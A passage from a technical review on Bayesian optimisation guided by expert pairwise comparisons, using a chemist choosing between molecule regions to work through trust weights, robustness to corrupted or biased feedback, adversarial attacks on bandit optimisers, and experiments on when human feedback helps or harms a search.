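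The Novartis data give a rough estimate of the limit for real experts. Choung and colleagues measured a self-agreement of about 0.6, which means that chemists gave the same answer about 80% of the time, if both answers were equally common. Someone who picks a favourite with a fixed probability of 89% would repeat themselves that often, and their limit would be about 2.1. The estimate is rough because it treats all pairs as equally difficult, whereas a chemist is probably close to certain about some pairs and guessing on others.

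The limit depends on how consistently the chemist answers, not on how strongly they feel. Asking a careless chemist more questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise the limit.

### What moves the thresholds

The figures so far assume a trust weight of 1, a starting variance of 1 and an objective measured in its original units. All three are choices made by whoever sets up the search. Let g be A's lead on the objective and v the starting variance of d. If the chemist always picks B, the number of comparisons needed is

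n = (g / (γv)) × (1 + exp(g/γ))

The trust weight γ has the strongest effect because it appears inside the exponential. For a lead of 0.4, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the number needed to overturn it from 1 to 3. The number rises to 17 at γ = 0.2 and 223 at γ = 0.1. The trust weight also multiplies the limit for inconsistent people. At γ = 0.2, the chemist who picks B 75% of the time can add at most 0.22 to B's score, which is too little to overturn a lead of 0.4. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest lowering γ as measurements accumulate.

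The starting variance v changes how quickly the model learns. A lead of 2 is lost after 5 comparisons with v = 4, 17 with v = 1 and 68 with v = 0.25. The limit for an inconsistent chemist stays the same, because enough comparisons outweigh any starting distribution. A smaller variance also reduces the damage from an untrained model, which diverts 21% of evaluations in the two-region example with v = 0.25, compared with 34% with v = 1.

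The units of the objective matter as much as the trust weight, though people may not think of choosing them as a decision about trust. Suppose the objective is the yield of a reaction, and A yields 100% and B 60%. If the program records yields as fractions, A's lead is 0.4, and one comparison in which the chemist prefers B overturns it. If it records percentages, the lead is 40, and overturning it takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ comparisons by the formula.

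Rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1 stops the threshold from depending on units, but makes it depend on which options are in the data. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, A's lead of 0.4 becomes 2 and takes 17 comparisons to overturn. If the program repeats the rescaling as new scores arrive, the threshold changes during the search. A trust weight's success on one problem is therefore weak evidence of how the same weight will behave on another.

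### Judgements treated as noisy measurements

A program can treat the chemist's judgements as imprecise measurements of the objective instead of learning a separate preference from them. The chemist estimates each molecule's score, and the surrogate model averages these estimates with the docking results, giving noisier data less weight. Bias in the chemist's judgements then has a much weaker effect.

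The weight of a measurement is one over the square of its standard deviation. If the chemist's estimates have twice the standard deviation of the evaluations, each counts for a quarter of an evaluation. With 0.3 estimates per evaluation, the chemist's share of the total weight is

(0.3 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.075 / 1.075 ≈ 7%

If the chemist rates a molecule 1.0 too high, the surrogate model's prediction for it ends up about 0.07 too high. The chemist would have to overrate B, whose true score is 0.6, by about 5.7 to bring it level with A.

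The chemist's share stays at 7% however long the search runs, because the ratio of estimates to evaluations stays the same. It falls only if estimates become rarer relative to evaluations. If the chemist gives 30 estimates during the first 100 evaluations and then leaves, the share falls to 0.7% after 1,000 evaluations. At three estimates per evaluation, however, 43% of the bias persists. Even at the original rate of 0.3, 23% persists if the program wrongly assumes that the chemist is as precise as the docking software.

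These shares apply where the search has both kinds of data. If the chemist gives A a low score before the search has docked anything similar, that score is the only evidence about that region, and it can keep the search away from A just as a pessimistic prior mean does.

Moderately biased information can still be useful. *Exploiting Correlated Auxiliary Feedback in Parameterized Bandits* (2023) tests a second signal that is correlated with the reward and whose average the learner knows only with an error. The signal helped as long as the error stayed within a limit. In the chemist's case, the extra estimates reduce the noise in the surrogate model, which may justify a bias of 0.07 when A leads by 0.4, but would not if two good molecules differed by 0.05.

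Switching from comparisons to scores doesn't itself remove bias. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) finds that comparisons need no fewer samples than ratings when both come from equally biased and uncertain people. The usual theoretical advantage of comparisons depends on assuming that they are free of the bias found in ratings. The chemist's estimates do less harm than the added preference because they are averaged with docking results that counteract them. The docking results never counteract the preference in this way when r and f are separate.

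Human ratings are far more dangerous when there are no measurements to check them against. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) studies a hiring committee that favours people who resemble its members. The committee sees only its own biased impression of a candidate, never the candidate's true value, and everyone it hires joins the committee. In the paper's simulations, one group's candidates are worth 0.4 on average and the other's 0.6. The committee's average rating of a group is that true value multiplied by the group's share of the committee. When the weaker group's share is 60%, both groups are rated 0.24 on average, and above that share the weaker group looks better. Each further hire from the weaker group then raises its share and its ratings.

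Faw and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of hires under an upper confidence bound method that ignores this bias. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, the method sometimes hired mostly from the weaker group even when the starting committee favoured the stronger one. They also point out that no method can do better without some assumption about how the ratings relate to true value. If the bias depends only on a group's share, regret grows slowly under a method that gives all remaining groups equal turns and drops one only after a clear difference in ratings. Equal turns keep the shares close to equal, so the ratings come to reflect the true ranking.

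### Guarantees when bad feedback is limited

Some theoretical work is about how much regret a given amount of bad feedback can cause in a search. Most of it covers *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward for it. The results usually leave out constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors, so they describe how regret grows but can't be used to predict how much a particular 50-evaluation search will lose.

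Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a model in which an adversary can alter the rewards by a total of at most C. This total is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward in each round. Standard methods base most of their decisions on a short early phase, so an adversary who alters the first few rewards, on the order of log T in a search of T rounds, can make the learner permanently discard the best option.

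To prevent this, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination method at different speeds. A slow copy receives only a small random share of the rounds, and therefore of the altered rewards, and it can override the faster copies. The combined method's regret grows in proportion to C. They also prove that this growth is unavoidable for any method that keeps regret as low as log T on clean data.

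Whether the budget C multiplies the ordinary regret or adds to it makes a large difference. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lists the 2018 method's bound for K options as K^1.5 × C√T, and the bound from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) as √(KT) + KC. With two options, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 50, the first expression is about 14,100 and the second is about 240. The first exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

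A small amount of conflicting feedback is enough to take over a method that has no such protection. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every option except one. Against a learner with regret of order log T, the attack succeeds if that amount exceeds the largest gap between the spared option and the others, and fails if it is smaller. In the two-region example the threshold is 0.4, the same as for the added preference. Subtracting 0.5 from every score from A makes A look like 0.5 and sends the search to B, while subtracting 0.3 leaves A at 0.7, still ahead of B.

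The attack soon stops the learner from choosing A, so the attacker seldom has to alter a score, and the total change grows only with log T. Raising B's scores instead would require a change in almost every round, since the learner keeps choosing B. By this measure, a chemist who marks down A needs to intervene much less often than one who marks up B. The budget used by Lykouris and colleagues does not show this difference, because it counts possible changes to options that the learner did not choose.

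Similar attacks work on Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes. *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) describes an attack that lowers the scores outside a target region until the highest-scoring point lies inside it. An unprotected search then moves into the region and stays there, even though the attacker never changes the scores inside it. The paper proves that the attack can succeed with a budget that is small compared with the length of the search.

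*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) illustrates the failure with a function that has a global peak and a lower local one. An adversary subtracts a third of the maximum value from each evaluation near the global peak until it has used up a budget of 3.5. An upper confidence bound search soon abandons that area. Over the 50 steps shown, it keeps sampling around the lower peak, even after the adversary's budget has run out.

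When C is known, they widen the uncertainty. With their standard settings, the search adds C to the number of standard deviations in the upper confidence bound. A budget of 3.5 would raise a multiple of 2 to 5.5, so the search would take much longer to rule out a region with a few bad results. This adds exploration, which is wasted if the feedback was honest. The bound on the added regret is of order C√(Γ(T)T), where Γ(T) is the *maximum information gain*, which measures how much T evaluations can reveal about the function.

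A later method, from *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022), reduces this to CΓ(T)^1.5. It evaluates the same points repeatedly and averages the results, so an adversary has to distort the feedback more to hide a point's true value. If Γ(T) were 10 after 10,000 evaluations, the multiplier on C would fall from about 316 to 32. However, repeating evaluations can be expensive in a laboratory, and the method requires knowing C in advance, when a laboratory can rarely tell how far its chemist will mislead the search.

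*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) limits the number of corrupted evaluations instead of their total size, because a single enormous error, such as one from a broken sensor, could exhaust any fixed budget. Its method handles scores within a plausible range as usual and gives less weight to those outside it. In a search of T evaluations, the average regret per evaluation falls towards zero if the number of corrupted evaluations grows no faster than T^¼, whatever their size. Ignoring constants, that is about 10 in a search of 10,000. Experiments suggest the method can tolerate more, on the order of T^⅓. It is better suited to rare, absurd errors than to the frequent, plausible ones that a chemist with a steady preference produces.

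Other results cover the *duelling bandit*, in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. Di and colleagues let an adversary reverse up to C of the T answers after seeing both the pair and the honest choice. When the reward depends linearly on m known features, regret is of order m√T + mC, and they prove that no method can do much better. Reversed answers become the main source of regret once there are more than about √T of them, which is 100 in a search with 10,000 comparisons. For a fixed set of options, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a bound under which average regret per round still approaches zero if total corruption grows more slowly than T.

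A person with a mistaken impression reverses only some answers, though. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models such a person by shifting the difference in value they perceive between two options. If option A is really 0.4 better than option B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a 40% chance of being chosen. A shift of 0.5 in B's favour raises that to 52%, so the person still chooses A nearly half the time.

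In one model, people improve with practice, so the largest possible shift in their feedback at round t shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. Even a learner that knows ρ must incur regret of order m × max(√T, T^ρ) in the worst case, where m is the number of dimensions and T is the number of rounds. For ρ up to 0.5, this grows no faster than with honest feedback. If ρ is 0.75, the T^ρ term after 10,000 rounds is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. If ρ is 1, the shift never shrinks and the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

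A chemist who prefers B for good reasons, such as ease of synthesis, has no reason to change that preference with practice, so the relevant case is ρ = 1. The budget C also grows in proportion to T, so the bounds allow the search to lose a constant amount on every evaluation. A steady but weak preference can be just as hard to rule out as a strong one, because the bounds depend on whether C keeps growing.

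Errors that affect all options equally are an exception. Bogunovic and colleagues cite a method by Kirschner and Krause that works despite a bounded error in every round, as long as the error does not depend on the option chosen. The method compares options with each other, so an error shared by both cancels out. A chemist who rates everything 0.5 too high on Mondays would do no lasting damage to such a search. A preference for B doesn't cancel, because it affects A and B differently.

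### How efficiently a wrong preference is learned

The theory of learning from honest comparisons also describes how quickly a search can learn the wrong goal. Kayal and colleagues prove that regret from Bradley-Terry comparisons grows on the order of √(Γ(T)T), which matches the best known order for a search that measures its objective directly. Previous bounds for comparisons were considerably worse. Their method repeatedly asks about the pair it is most uncertain about and drops options that are unlikely to be the person's favourite.

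This theory defines the goal as whatever the person prefers, so its guarantee also covers a chemist who prefers B. The method will find B efficiently and drop A. A comparison is usually much cheaper than an experiment, so a program that collects both can easily end up with a more accurate model of the chemist than of the objective.

The sample counts in the same paper suggest that a method can learn a simple preference much faster than a complicated objective. Let ε be the allowed error, meaning that the person would prefer their true favourite to the method's choice with probability at most ½ + ε. For a function that is linear in m features, the number of comparisons needed is of order m/ε². For rougher functions, which the *Matérn* family of models describes, it is of order 1/ε^(2 + m/ν), where a larger ν means a smoother function. With ten features, ε = 0.1 and ν = 2.5, the first expression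 gives 1,000 and the second a million. The number of directly measured scores needed has a similar lower bound. A chemist's simple preference for small molecules may therefore be easy to model long before the search has enough data to model how binding depends on structure.

Kayal and colleagues also explain why comparing very different options is inefficient. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the best and worst options differ by 10, and the worst would win only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Repeated wins by the best option therefore reveal very little about the size of the difference. The formula for a consistent chemist likewise implies that an estimate of 10 would take about 220,000 comparisons. Kayal and colleagues' method gradually restricts its questions to options that are nearly equally good, where the answers are more informative.

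The theorem applies only once T is large enough, and only if the learner knows which family of functions the preference belongs to. The paper also presents the comparison with the lower bound for measured scores as an informal argument, because the two kinds of feedback have different noise. The result concerns the rate of learning, so it can't be used to predict after how many comparisons the feedback will dominate a given search.

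### From two options to a whole library

The counts of 1, 4, 17 and 64 hold only if every comparison is between A and B. When the program picks pairs at random from the molecules it has evaluated, many pairs will come from the same region. If 10 of 100 evaluated molecules are from A, only about 18% of random pairs compare A with B, so it would take about 94 questions to get 17 such comparisons. The proportion falls further as the search concentrates on B.

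A larger library also makes an untrained preference model more disruptive. Suppose one molecule scores 1.0 and 99 others score 0.6, and the model draws an independent preference for each, with the same spread as before. The search picks the best molecule only about 4% of the time, compared with 66% when there is only one other molecule, because at least one of the 99 nearly always draws a preference high enough to overtake it. Real preference models give similar molecules similar preferences, so the draws are less independent and the effect is smaller.

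That similarity also lets one comparison affect the estimates for many molecules. If the chemist picks a molecule from B over one from A, the preference model may raise its estimates for everything that resembles the first and lower them for everything that resembles the second. A region can then lose its lead after a handful of comparisons that involve only a few of its molecules. Bogunovic and colleagues describe the same problem for corrupted measurements, where one altered sample can damage the surrogate model's predictions for many nearby points.

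The assumed similarity can also weaken the chemist's influence. If the model treats the molecules in A and B as similar, each comparison has little effect on the difference between them, and the chemist may need many more comparisons than the table suggests. With continuous settings, such as the dial in the earlier example, there may be no threshold number of comparisons.

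## What have experiments with conflicting feedback found?

Kristiadi and colleagues ran an experiment in which an expert gave occasional feedback based on preferences that directly opposed the objective. The search moved towards the options the expert preferred, and did so more strongly when the expert gave feedback more often. Sparse feedback can therefore pull a search away from the best scores, but the experiment did not measure how much feedback that takes.

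### An occasional expert with a different goal

The program trained the preference model in a separate process from the search, so the search never waited for the expert. It used the latest version of the preference model, with a trust weight γ of 1. Each step had a 0.1 or 0.25 probability of bringing three newly labelled pairs, an average of 30 or 75 pairs per 100 evaluations.

The objectives were Ackley and Lévy, two functions that researchers commonly use to test optimisation methods, each with ten dimensions. Both have many local peaks around a single best point. The simulated expert cared only about a point's *norm*, written ‖x‖, which is its distance from the origin. It scored every point by

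s(x) = −(‖x‖ − c)²

and always chose the point with the higher score. The constant c was 100 for Ackley and 22 for Lévy, so the expert's favourite points lay far from the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues state that the best point has a norm of 0 on both functions.

The search moved towards points with larger norms when feedback came at the lower rate, and it followed the expert's preference more closely at the higher rate. The researchers plot these results as curves but do not state how close the search came to 100 or 22, or how much it lost on the objective. They present this outcome as useful because an expert could give such feedback to keep a search within limits that the objective leaves out.

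The claim about the norms is correct for Ackley but does not match the usual definition of Lévy. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (Huang, Filstroff and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard Lévy formula in an appendix. Its best point is where every coordinate equals 1. In ten dimensions, that point has a norm of √10, or about 3.2, and the origin scores 1.4 below it. The claim would hold if the experiment's code shifted the function. The discrepancy hardly affects the test, because the expert's favourites conflict with the objective in either case. Under the standard formula, every point with a norm of 22 scores at least 22 below the best one.

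The search's starting point probably matters more. If the coordinates covered the ranges usual for these functions (±32.768 for Ackley and ±10 for Lévy), a random starting point would have a norm of about 60 on Ackley and 18 on Lévy. The objective would reward moving inwards from there, and the expert would reward staying put or moving outwards. On Ackley, moving outwards would also barely lower the objective. Ignoring ripples, it falls by about 19.5 between a norm of 0 and a norm of 60, but by only 0.4 between 60 and 100. The experiment may therefore show more about how feedback keeps a search from reaching a good region than about how it draws a search out of one.

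The expert's preference was also unusually easy to learn, because every pair gave information about the same quantity. The expert never made a mistake, so its influence had no upper limit, unlike that of the less consistent Novartis chemists.

The experiment used only two feedback rates and one trust weight, which are too few to find the point at which feedback outweighs the objective. Finding it would require runs at many rates and weights, on objectives where the gap between the expert's favourite and the best option is known.

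### Accurate feedback that made the search worse

Kristiadi and colleagues also simulated an expert who always preferred whichever point lay closer to the true optimum. They used Ackley and Lévy again, and added the ten-dimensional Rastrigin and six-dimensional Hartmann functions. At the lower feedback rate, the expert labelled fewer than 100 pairs on average, which was enough to significantly improve a search with a Gaussian process on all four functions. The results also varied less when feedback arrived more often.

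Kristiadi and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian process with a small neural network that estimates its own uncertainty. Feedback usually helped this search too, but on Hartmann it made the results worse, even though the expert was right. The researchers think the fixed trust weight, γ, was to blame, and suggest lowering it during the search. A preference model trained on a few dozen pairs only approximates the expert's preferences, so its peak can lie some distance from the optimum. If γ stays at 1, that error continues to affect the search even after the surrogate model becomes the better guide.

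The scale of the objective may have made this worse. Hartmann's scores span only about 3.3, while Ackley's span more than 20. Unless the program rescaled the scores, a gap of 1 in the preference model would have had much more influence on Hartmann than on Ackley. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the search with a Gaussian process used the same weight on Hartmann and improved.

The last set of runs used three docking datasets, Kinase, AmpC and D4. The labels came from the model that Choung and colleagues had trained on the choices of 35 chemists. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that a small amount of feedback can usefully bias the search here too.

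This is the closest of their tests to the chemist who prefers region B. It is unclear whether it involved a conflict, because the paper does not report whether the chemists' model ranks any other molecule above the one that docks best. The simulated chemist was more consistent than the real ones, because it always chose the molecule with the higher learned score.

### Experts who are right about most pairs

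Huang and colleagues varied how often the expert was right. Their program asks all its questions before the search begins. It then trains one neural network to predict both the expert's comparisons and the measured scores. The two tasks share every layer of the network except the last, so the comparisons give the surrogate model a rough shape for the objective before any measurements arrive. At the j-th evaluation, the training gives the comparisons a weight of

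0.95^(j−1) / (0.95^(j−1) + 1)

and gives the measurements the rest. The weight on the comparisons is 50% at the first evaluation, 27% at the twentieth and 7.5% at the fiftieth.

To simulate mistaken experts, the researchers added a random function to the objective and had the expert compare options by the distorted result. Stronger distortions made the experts less accurate, with the share of pairs they ordered correctly ranging from 90% down to 50%. Each expert answered 100 questions, and the search then made 50 evaluations. The researchers repeated this 50 times on each of four test functions, which had one to ten dimensions.

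More accurate experts sped up the search more. An expert who was right about 80% of pairs made the search between 1 and 25 times as fast, depending on the function. When the expert was right about at least 60% of pairs, the final result was at least as good as without advice, and most of the benefit came early. Only the expert who was right about 50% of pairs made the search worse.

Most of these experts probably conflicted with the objective, since a random distortion can easily move its highest point. Their advice still helped because the search used it to learn the objective's general shape and relied increasingly on measurements to find the peak. If the program had instead added the same beliefs to the objective with a fixed weight, it could have stayed at the wrong peak indefinitely. The share of pairs that an expert orders correctly is therefore a poor guide to the harm they can do,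 unless one also knows how the program uses the answers.

The 50% expert does no better than a coin toss on a random pair, but unlike a guesser's, its answers follow a consistent false function, which the network can learn. An expert whose ranking ran mostly against the objective would be right about fewer than half of all pairs. Huang and colleagues did not simulate such an expert, so their results cover experts who are mistaken but not experts who are opposed to the objective.

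They also varied the number of comparisons. With only 10, the search did worse than with none, perhaps because the network overfitted to so few answers. More comparisons usually made the search faster, but on some functions 100 were barely better than 50. Huang and colleagues suggest that on easy functions, a large number of comparisons can "dominate" the measurements and slow the search, and that the weight on the comparisons should then fall faster. But the results would look much the same if the network had already learned everything useful from the first 50. Telling the two explanations apart would require varying how fast the weight falls.

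In a separate test with error-free labels, the network learned preferences quickly, and it would learn a misleading preference just as quickly. On three datasets, it predicted 80% to 83% of new pairs correctly after 50 comparisons and 84% to 87% after 100. A standard Gaussian-process model of preferences predicted 67% to 71% correctly after 50 comparisons and 69% to 79% after 100.

Huang and colleagues then tried the method with eight students. For each of three two-dimensional functions, the students had two minutes to memorise plots of the function, and then answered 25 questions about which of two points had the larger value. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 88%, and averaged 70%, 71.5% and 76.5% on the three functions. The researchers report that the students' answers clearly sped up the search, which made 20 evaluations.

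The accuracy of any one student is uncertain, because a person who guessed would get at least 16 of the 25 questions right about 11% of the time, and five of the 24 scores were 16 or lower. The students were also trying to recall the objective itself and had no reason to want anything else, so the study covers mistaken beliefs but not competing goals.

### Reversed answers and the choice of questions

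*Preference elicitation* means working out what a person values by asking them questions. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a program can do this when some of the answers are wrong. They used eight real datasets from fields such as education, medicine and marketing, with 14 to 118 options to rank. Simulated decision-makers, each with a known set of preferences, answered 20 to 80 comparisons. The researchers reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers.

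They compared two ways of learning from the answers. Their own Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences and updates those probabilities after each answer. An older method treats each answer as a constraint that the person's preferences must satisfy, and drops some constraints if they contradict one another. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the correct order of a pair.

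| Dataset | Bayesian, no reversals | Bayesian, 30% reversed | Constraints, no reversals | Constraints, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierry's choice (14 options) | 0.936 | 0.856 | 0.959 | 0.799 |
| Couple's embryos (51 options) | 0.904 | 0.872 | 0.906 | 0.852 |
| UK universities (118 options) | 0.888 | 0.850 | 0.887 | 0.833 |

Across all eight datasets, reversing 30% of the answers lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.08 with the Bayesian method and by 0.04 to 0.16 with constraints. When every answer was correct, the Bayesian method's tolerance for wrong answers made it slightly less accurate than the constraint method on seven of the eight.

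The constraint method did not always improve with more comparisons. On the two smallest datasets, it was slightly less accurate with 80 than with 60. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger set of comparisons also includes more reversed ones, and a single wrong constraint can rule out the person's true preferences.

These losses are small partly because the researchers reversed the answers for the pairs closest in value, reasoning that real people are most likely to make mistakes there. Someone with a different goal would also reverse pairs that are far apart in value, as the chemist does when choosing B over A. The score also measures only how well the program recovers a person's preferences, whether or not they conflict with an objective.

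Wang and colleagues also compared seven ways of choosing which pairs to ask about, on small problems with 6 to 10 options. Choosing at random was the worst at reducing uncertainty about the person's preferences. But when Kristiadi and colleagues measured the search itself, random pairs led to better results than BALD, a method that picks the pairs whose answers should reveal most about the preference model. This happened even though the expert was helpful.

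They also tried pairs that the preference model rated almost equal, and these did worse than random pairs too. Pairs that it rated very differently did better than the near-ties, but not significantly better than random pairs. This seems at odds with the theory of Kayal and colleagues, in which comparisons between nearly equal options are more informative. But that theory concerns noisy answers and a search whose only goal is to find the person's favourite. When the expert makes no mistakes and labels three pairs at a time, comparing two very different options may be more useful because it indicates the general direction in which to search.

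A question can reveal a lot about a person without helping the search, for instance if it is about options that the search does not need to revisit. Huang and colleagues selected their questions with a version of BALD and got good results. However, they drew the questions from a pool of 2,000 pairs and asked them before the search began, and they did not compare the search with one that used randomly chosen questions.

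### Do people give conflicting feedback?

The simulated experts give feedback that conflicts with the objective because researchers programmed them to. Studies of people show that they want to redirect an optimiser, but it is less clear whether they want something other than the objective.

In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022), Chan, Dudley and colleagues asked 40 novice designers to tune a method for touching distant objects in virtual reality. The method had four settings, such as how far the virtual hand reaches and when the controller vibrates. The two goals were to touch targets quickly and to avoid overshooting them. Twenty designers adjusted the settings themselves for up to an hour. The other 20 tested 40 designs proposed by Bayesian optimisation. They then chose their final designs from those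 that no other tested design had beaten on both goals.

The designs from the optimiser group overshot by 1.5 cm on average, compared with 2.2 cm for the self-directed group, a statistically significant difference. The self-directed group's designs were slightly faster, at 1,120 milliseconds per target against 1,185, but that difference was not significant. The self-directed designers tried 271 designs each on average, though they formally evaluated only about 12, but they covered less of the range of possible settings than the optimiser did with 40.

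Chan and colleagues conclude that the self-directed designers favoured speed at the expense of accuracy. One of these designers described doing so during the fine-tuning stage. The optimiser put the two goals on a common scale, on which 350 milliseconds counted as much as half a centimetre of error. If that scale extends to errors of more than a centimetre, the self-directed group gave up 1.4 units of accuracy for 0.19 units of speed.

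The designers may have had a different goal, because someone who cares mainly about speed would accept the trade-off. Or they may never have found the more accurate designs. Six of them described something like getting stuck, and one was unhappy with the result but reluctant to start again from a different design. If such designers gave feedback to an optimiser, their feedback might favour familiar designs over better ones, and a preference model could not distinguish this from a real preference for speed.

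In the optimiser group, six designers wanted to tell the program about their own ideas, especially when they disagreed with its proposals. One wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch, which the program never offered. Another wanted to skip designs they "knew wouldn't work". The designers had no way to give the program this advice, so the study did not test whether it would have improved or worsened the result.

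Some of the disagreement was about exploration. The designers expected each proposal to be better than the last, and were confused when the program tried a design whose quality was uncertain and it turned out to be poor. One thought the program had gone in the wrong direction just as things were going well. With a veto, these designers might have blocked evaluations that the program needed to learn. Even if they judged every design accurately, their vetoes could harm the search, because a poor result can lower the model's uncertainty about a whole region of the design space.

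Designers who worked with the optimiser produced better designs and reported less mental effort, but they felt much less in control and felt less ownership of the result. Chan and colleagues suggest giving designers ways to steer the search with partial ideas. Disagreements like those in this study would then reach the optimiser as human feedback, including any that conflict with the objective.

Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise In the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, compared how people with different levels of experience guided a program on three tasks: summarising text, enhancing the colours of photographs and simplifying 3D models. Sixty people, 20 per task, ranked the program's proposals until they were satisfied. Novices and people with intermediate experience reached the same measured quality as the experienced participants, and the novices were significantly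 more satisfied with the results.

The experienced participants may have wanted something that the quality measures did not capture, like a chemist who cares about synthesis, or they may have had higher standards for the same thing. The slides that present the study give no effect sizes. Each task had 20 participants divided into three levels of experience, so each group had only about seven people, and a moderate difference in quality between novices and experts could easily go unnoticed. People at every level of experience believed that they had given the program clear feedback, so their confidence does not indicate whose feedback to trust.

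Three of the same researchers worked on a larger study, which they wrote up in 2022 and published in 2026. In it, Ou and colleagues compared six interfaces for giving feedback, including rating scales, choices between two options and rankings of longer lists. They collected data from 635 people and kept 360 after quality checks, with 30 for each combination of interface and task. The checks removed, for example, people who answered implausibly fast or took part more than once, so the results reflect more careful feedback than a program would get from an unfiltered crowd.

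Ranking a list took longer per round than rating one option or choosing between two, but Ou and colleagues recommend lists, with a way for people to show how far apart the options are. A chemist could then indicate that B is only slightly better than A, which the program cannot infer from consistent pairwise choices.

Ou and colleagues did not test for conflict with an objective or measure how often people change their goal partway through. Participants also had at most 20 rounds and could stop as soon as they were satisfied. To detect a change of goal, a program would have to repeat some early questions later and determine whether a person who reversed an answer had made a mistake or changed their mind.

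Discarding undecided answers could also make a weak preference look stronger. Participants could mark two options as equal or say they did not know, but the preference-based optimisers ignored these answers. Suppose a chemist compares A and B 100 times, picks B 20 times and A 5 times, and calls them equal in the other 75. Without the ties, B wins 80% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model puts it about 1.4 ahead. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, B wins 57.5% and is only about 0.3 ahead. With a trust weight of 1, the first estimate outweighs A's lead of 0.4 on the objective, but the second does not. Discarding undecided answers could affect experts most, because the experienced participants in the 2023 study by Ou and colleagues gave more of them than the novices.

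## When should the search follow the person and not the measured objective?

The search should follow the chemist if nobody can make the molecules in region A, but it should follow the docking scores if the chemist prefers region B only because they wrongly think its molecules bind better. The chemist gives the same comparisons in both cases, so a program that receives only comparisons cannot determine whether the error is in the chemist's belief or in the objective.

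### Two explanations for the same preference

Suppose first that the chemist and the docking program are answering the same question. The chemist's choice is then a guess at a number the program can compute, and it has no further use once the program has computed it. Even informed guesses can be poor. The students Huang and colleagues tested misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs. A laboratory also pays for measurements because it expects some to contradict its experts. If it overrules every surprising result, it will find only molecules the chemist already liked.

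Suppose the chemist knows something the docking program leaves out. Dang and colleagues tested how much this can matter by hiding known drugs in a library of 100,000 molecules. Their search learned from pairwise choices based on solubility and toxicity as well as binding. After screening 6% of the library, it had found up to 16 of 37 known drugs for one protein and 37 of 58 for another. A random 6% would contain about two and three, respectively. Searches based on several properties also found more drugs than searches based on binding alone. The test somewhat favours these searches, because a molecule usually becomes a drug only if its other properties are acceptable too, but a laboratory looking for drugs also cares about those properties.

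Experts may also discover what the objective lacks only after seeing results. Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that experts sometimes realise only late in a campaign that they have been looking for the wrong material. Their paper, *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, describes a campaign to develop tungsten-based alloys for use above 2,000°C. The team first required a yield strength of more than 50 MPa at that temperature. In the second batch they added requirements for ductility, and in the third they lowered the strength requirement to 40 MPa to make ductile alloys easier to find. A search that kept to the original requirements would have rejected an alloy with a strength of 45 MPa, even if it met the revised ones.

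Comparisons alone cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose r(B) − r(A) = 1, so the chemist picks B 73% of the time. The chemist might wrongly believe that B scores 1 higher than A and care about nothing else, or might know that B scores 0.4 lower but value its easier synthesis at 1.4, which also leaves B ahead by 1. Each answer has the same probability in both cases, so collecting more comparisons would not help. The same is true of any preference model, because one can read r as a false belief about f, or subtract f from r and read the remainder as a second goal.

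The program still has to choose a region. With these numbers, going to A loses 1 if the second goal is real, and going to B loses 0.4 if the chemist is mistaken. B is the better choice if the probability that the goal is real exceeds 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. This calculation assumes that a gap of 1 in r is worth 1 on the objective, which we can't establish from the comparisons either.

### Showing the scores and asking again

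The program can learn more by showing the chemist the measured scores and asking the question again. The chemist's preference for B should change if it came from a mistaken belief, but not if it reflects a separate goal. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest this method in a footnote as a way to correct biased labels, though they did not try it. Finding out why the chemist prefers B can also help.

One repeated question is weak evidence, because people do not answer consistently. Once the mistaken chemist knows that A leads by 0.4, the Bradley-Terry formula still gives a 40% chance that they pick B. The chemist with a separate goal still picks B 73% of the time. Suppose the program asks about 20 pairs, each with one molecule from A and one from B, and concludes that the chemist has a separate goal if they pick B at least 12 times. If the answers are independent, the program will be wrong about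 6% of the time for either chemist. It should also repeat some questions without showing the scores, because some answers change anyway, as about one in five did for the Novartis chemists.

The test can fail if the scores influence the chemist in other ways. They may judge the molecule by its score and give less thought to synthesis, an effect called anchoring, or they may trust the score over their own judgement. In both cases, a chemist with a real concern would switch to A, and the program would treat the concern as a mistake. The program can check for this by including a few pairs in which the higher-scoring molecule is clearly unusable, for example because it has a group that the laboratory is not allowed to handle. If the chemist picks those molecules too, they are probably just following the scores.

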